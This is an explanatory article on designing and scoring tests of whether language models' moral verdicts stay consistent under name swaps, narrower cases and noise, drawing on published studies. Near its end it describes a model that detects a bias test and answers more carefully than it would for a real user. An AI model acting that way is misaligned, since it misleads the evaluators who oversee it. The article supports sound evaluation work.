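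Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that being able to read a value from a model's internal representations doesn't show that the model uses it. Removing or adding a value direction changed the text that a larger OLMo model produced, but there was no comparison with random directions, and the largest changes came from pushing the model far outside its normal range. Such a large disturbance might change the model's output regardless of what the direction represented.

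A direction can also detect a trait in training data without predicting how much misalignment the data will cause. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used directions for traits such as dishonesty to screen their training data. The directions detected the false news stories but gave similar readings for the two ways of presenting them, although one caused more misalignment. Measures of what the model treated as true also disagreed. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, the model wrote them in response to open questions but still gave the correct answers higher probability in multiple choice. A truth probe became less able to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. A tester who used only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

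None of this work directly tests swapping the agent and the patient. The closest test is a set of 23 paired phrases in which Liga and colleagues changed only who bears the harm, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged harm to others more strongly, and in none did they judge it less strongly. The agent is the same in both versions of each pair, so the pairs don't show whether a model can handle reversed roles.

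Researchers could test that with the same copying method. They could give a model *Ana lied to Ben* and *Ben lied to Ana*, ask whether Ana acted wrongly, and copy one attention head's output at a time from the first run into the second. Copying some heads should make the model more likely to blame Ana. If the same heads have this effect for theft and betrayal, and for other names and word orders, the model probably has a reusable way of connecting blame to the person who acted. If each verb depends on different heads, the model's correct verdicts may come from something closer to a lookup table.

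## Building and scoring a test

A full test of whether a model's moral verdicts fit together has six steps:

1. Choose a set of acts and collect the model's verdict on each one alone.
2. Generate related cases by swapping the people, narrowing the act, and combining it with other acts.
3. Have people mark how the verdicts on related cases should compare.
4. Check that the model knows who did what, and that it accepts that the narrower act falls under the broader one.
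5. Ask every question several times to measure the noise.
6. Count the violations of each relation and correct the counts for noise.

Suppose a tester starts with 30 acts, such as lying to a buyer. Writing each with Ana as the agent and again with Ben gives 60 descriptions. Each description gets one question about each person's conduct and one about who did what to whom, for 180 questions. Three narrower versions of each act add 210 more: 30 about the broad acts, 90 about whether each narrower case falls under its broad act, and 90 about whether Ana acted wrongly. Rating 150 pairs of acts in both orders adds 300, for a total of 690 questions, or 3,450 if the tester asks each one five times. Running them costs little, and most of the work is in the third step.

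### Marking the relations

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general form for such tests, in which questions that satisfy a relation P must have correct answers that satisfy a relation Q. For example, a model that assigns Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must assign it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If the model assigns 40 percent instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which.

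Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. A moral test can assume only that no acceptable set of verdicts would violate the relation. The people who mark the relations can then disagree about how bad Ana's lie was, as long as they agree that Ben's identical lie is just as bad.

Reviewers should check the altered cases without seeing any model's answers, and the wording of their instructions matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their altered Reddit posts. Both judged that every post preserved the core conflict, and 94 percent passed all five checks. Yet changing the narrator can alter what a reader infers about a person's motives even if the conflict stays the same. It is better to ask reviewers whether a reasonable person could judge the two versions differently, and if so, why.

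Skipping this step can produce many false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 automatic tests of three older language models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". The models failed 18 percent of the tests on average, and up to 80 percent for some relations. But the paper warns that the ambiguity of language makes false positives hard to avoid, so some of those failures may be faults in the tests.

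A tester can reduce this problem by using only relations that hold without exception, but will then find fewer faults. If the test includes rules that allow exceptions, people also need to check each apparent violation for a fact that would justify it.

### Checking that the model understood

Before scoring an answer as a moral failure, the tester should check that the model can say who lied to whom, or that it accepts Ana's false assurance as a lie. A wrong answer about who lied still counts as a failure, but of role binding rather than moral judgment.

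The tester should report how many cases fail these checks. Otherwise, readers could see an excellent score without knowing that the model misunderstood 90 percent of the cases and was scored only on the rest.

### Correcting for noise

Suppose a model would judge Ana's lie and Ben's lie alike, but each answer independently flips with probability *p*. The two answers will differ if the first flips and the second doesn't, or the reverse:

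apparent violations = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.05, a perfectly systematic judge will seem to break the relation in 9.5 percent of pairs.

The same formula gives the noise floor. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, uses it to work backward from repeated answers to the error rate. Writing *r* for the noise floor,

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

A noise floor of 9.5 percent yields *p* = 0.05. In Birnbaum's example, 20 percent of repeated answers differ, so *p* is about 0.113.

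Subtracting the noise floor from the observed violations isn't quite right, because noise also hides some real violations by making mismatched answers agree. The corrected rate is

real violations = (observed violations − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*)

If 20 percent of swapped pairs mismatch and the noise floor is 9.5 percent, the real rate is 10.5 / 0.81, or about 13 percent.

The floor depends on how many answers the tester compares. With three runs, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, yes-or-no verdicts disagree at a rate of 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times the rate for two runs. A tester would therefore have to convert the study's figure before using it here.

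In the three-question test of subsumption, the contradictory pattern is yes, yes, no: the kind of act is wrong, this case belongs to it, but this case isn't wrong. If all three underlying answers are yes, noise produces this pattern by flipping only the third, at a rate of (1 − *p*)² × *p*, or 4.5 percent. Other consistent sets of answers give different rates:

| Underlying answers | Flips needed to get yes, yes, no | Rate at *p* = 0.05 |
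|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes; or yes, no, no; or no, yes, no | One | 4.5% |
| Yes, no, yes; or no, yes, yes; or no, no, no | Two | 0.24% |
| No, no, yes | Three | 0.01% |

Noise also affects the score that counts only cases where the model answers yes to the first two questions. If the underlying answers are always yes, 5 percent of those cases will look like contradictions. But if the model judges only half of the cases to be lies and excuses the other half, it will occasionally call an excused case a lie by accident, and that case will almost always look like a contradiction. The apparent rate rises to 9.5 percent, although the model's underlying answers never contradict each other. Taking the majority of three answers to each screening question mostly fixes this by cutting the error rate for each from 5 percent to 0.7 percent.

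These formulas assume that every question is equally noisy, which is rarely true. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits flipped a model's verdict most often on posts where its verdicts were already inconsistent. The true-and-error models that Birnbaum uses account for this by estimating a separate error rate for each question. According to *Individual true and error model*, these models developed from work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971.

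The tester therefore has to run both versions of a pair repeatedly. Suppose the model's underlying verdict is to condemn both Ana and Ben, but its answer flips in 5 percent of runs for Ana and 20 percent for Ben. It will then condemn Ana in 95 percent of runs and Ben in 80 percent, which looks like a bias in Ben's favor. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* reports a related problem in studies of gambling, where symmetric, independent noise can make risk-neutral people appear to avoid or seek risk.

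Some models can be set to give nearly the same answer every time, which brings the measured noise floor close to zero. But a verdict that is stable under repetition may still flip when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the color of a car, so not every mismatch is meaningful. Comparing swaps with irrelevant changes gives a fairer baseline than repetition does.

The test also needs enough pairs to distinguish real violations from noise. With a noise floor of 9.5 percent, a perfectly systematic judge would produce 19 apparent violations in 200 pairs on average, but could easily produce 27 by chance. A test of that size therefore can't reliably distinguish an observed rate of 13 percent from noise. A test with 2,000 pairs could do so for any rate above about 11 percent.

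### Four imagined judges

Four hypothetical judges give verdicts with no noise. The first condemns everyone. The second condemns everyone in any description that contains a keyword such as "lied" or "stole". The third gives each act a fixed value and condemns anyone whose acts add up to a negative total. The fourth follows rules with exceptions, such as that deceiving someone is wrong unless both people have agreed to a game of bluffing.

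Here are their answers to "Did Ana act wrongly?":

| Case | Condemns everyone | Keywords | Adds values | Rules with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lied to Ben about the brakes of her red car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the car is blue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben lied to Ana about the brakes of his car | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ana told Ben the brakes were fine, knowing they had failed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
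| Ana lied to Ben about her cards in a poker game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana told Ben the truth about the brakes | Yes | No | No | No |

The change of color doesn't distinguish the judges, because they all pass. The swap separates the first two judges from the last two. The keyword judge fails on the false assurance, and the judge that condemns everyone fails on the honest sale. Only the poker game separates the judge that adds from the judge with exceptions.

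The verdict should be the same in the second and fourth cases as in the first, and different in the other three. The first two judges each satisfy two of these five relations, so they would get the same overall score for very different reasons. A tester should therefore report a separate score for each relation.

The adding judge could pass the poker test by luck. If a lie is worth −3 and playing poker is worth 3, Ana's total is 0, so the judge excuses her bluff. But it would also excuse her for lying about the brakes while she and Ben play poker. To catch this, the test must include both kinds of lie in both settings.

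Ratings would also distinguish the last two judges, since only the fourth can give Ana more credit for repaying Ben than for an equally good gift to a charity. A tester should report such differences separately from the count of violations.

It's worth running judges like these through the scoring program before testing a real model, as the study of two-act profiles did with its artificial additive judge. A weak model can serve the same purpose. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models list the same moral considerations after irrelevant material is added to a case, and all eight of their main models did well. They then ran a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to check that their measure could detect failure. In several conditions, the tiny model's lists for the clean and altered versions of a case were no more alike than lists for unrelated cases typically are.

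### What can go wrong

**Forced choices.** If a model regards two acts as equally bad, a forced choice between them makes it appear to prefer one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Allowing neutral answers also changed how well models' stated values matched their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the questions about values allowed them. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, since few definite choices were left to compare.

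*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two states that a forced choice hides. In indifference, nothing the judge cares about favors either option, as when choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In conflict, strong priorities favor opposite options, as when choosing whether to save your mother or 1,000 strangers. A judge forced to choose in either state may answer arbitrarily and so look inconsistent.

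Some priorities can't be applied to one case at a time. For example, a judge who wants kidneys shared fairly between two towns can't say who should get the next one without knowing who got the others. If a tester asks about each kidney separately, the judge's answers may look erratic even though the principle is clear. This is a bigger problem for questions about allocation than for questions about whether one person wronged another.

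A neutral option doesn't always make much difference. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that it rarely shifted models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered a coin flip between two patients, models chose it much less often than people did. Yet most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested on similar cases nearly always chose at random. Because models vary so much, the safest approach is to run the test with and without a neutral option and report how often each model gives a neutral answer. If a model condemns Ana but says "it depends" about Ben's identical lie, that should count as a mismatch.

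**Familiar items.** A model may already know the accepted answer to a published case. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings matched people's on 30 published moral scenarios, but not after small wording changes that altered the meaning. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two alike. The paper tested models that are now old, but its method is still useful. A model that does much better on published cases than on new ones with the same structure is probably relying on memory.

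Using recent material limits overlap between a test and a model's training data, but only temporarily. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts from early 2025 for this reason, but newer models may have been trained on those posts. Generating new cases for each test is safer.

**Shared conversations.** If a model judges Ana and Ben in the same conversation, it can make its answers match. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. In 10.9 percent of cases, the two answers added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 percent. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, the rate fell to 2.9 percent. But other kinds of consistency didn't improve, and the rate of large mismatches between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

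Asking about Ana and Ben in separate conversations is the better test of everyday use, because the two questions would usually come from different users. Asking about both in one conversation tests whether the model can recognize the relation between the cases when it sees them together. A model that fails only in separate conversations seems to know the principle but not apply it reliably.

Hundreds of short stories about Ana and Ben don't look like ordinary requests, so a model may detect that it is being tested for bias. It may then check whether it would give the same answer with the names reversed, and answer more carefully than it would for a real user. Testers can check for this by putting the same facts into ordinary tasks, such as helping Ben write a complaint, and comparing the violation rates. Even this may not hide the test completely, but a good score on both the stories and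 the tasks is stronger evidence than a good score on the stories alone.

Searching for items that a model fails is a good way to find faults, but those items can't show how often the model fails in general. In a test of a chess program, Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for positions that the program evaluated inconsistently, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Liga and colleagues used one set of phrases to pick out the attention heads involved in moral judgment. Because this selection inflated the results on those phrases, they measured the heads' effects with new ones. Likewise, a tester who rewrites a story until the model fails needs fresh stories to estimate the violation rate.

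### Judging without an agreed moral truth

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues argue that outside extreme cases, evaluators should stop trying to measure models against a moral ground truth. They propose asking of a model what people in a diverse society ask of one another, which is to be reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- can justify them with adequate reasons,
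- is consistent across morally similar situations, and
- makes reasonable mistakes.

The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who can't agree on the moral truth can still aim to cooperate. Consistency makes cooperation easier because it lets others predict how an agent will respond to a reason.

Swaps and subsumptions mainly test the third requirement, but they also help test the second. Snoswell and colleagues say that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat it as equally binding in similar cases. Checking whether a model extends Ana's excuse to other sellers tests this directly. None of the 69 evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey investigated whether models' justifications were the basis for their verdicts.

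A judge can be consistently wrong, like one who approves of any lie that makes money. Birnbaum describes two people in an earlier experiment who chose the plainly worse of two gambles 60 times out of 60, though they were almost perfectly consistent on hundreds of other choices. He stresses that a "true" preference in his models systematically drives a person's choices but need not be correct.

Models can be consistent in this way too. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail, it rarely broke their rule that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a defendant. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it switched from denying bail to granting it after they made the record worse. They suggest the model did well because each case had only a few features, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. They caution that its decisions weren't necessarily legally correct.

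The objection is right that consistency isn't enough, but the test is still useful. If a model condemns Ana and excuses Ben for the same act, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever moral view is correct. To catch judges who are consistently wrong, a tester can add cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as selling a stranger a car with failed brakes and lying about it for profit. These cases check Snoswell and colleagues' first requirement. They would expose the judge who approves of profitable lies, but not one who is wrong only on questions where reasonable people disagree.
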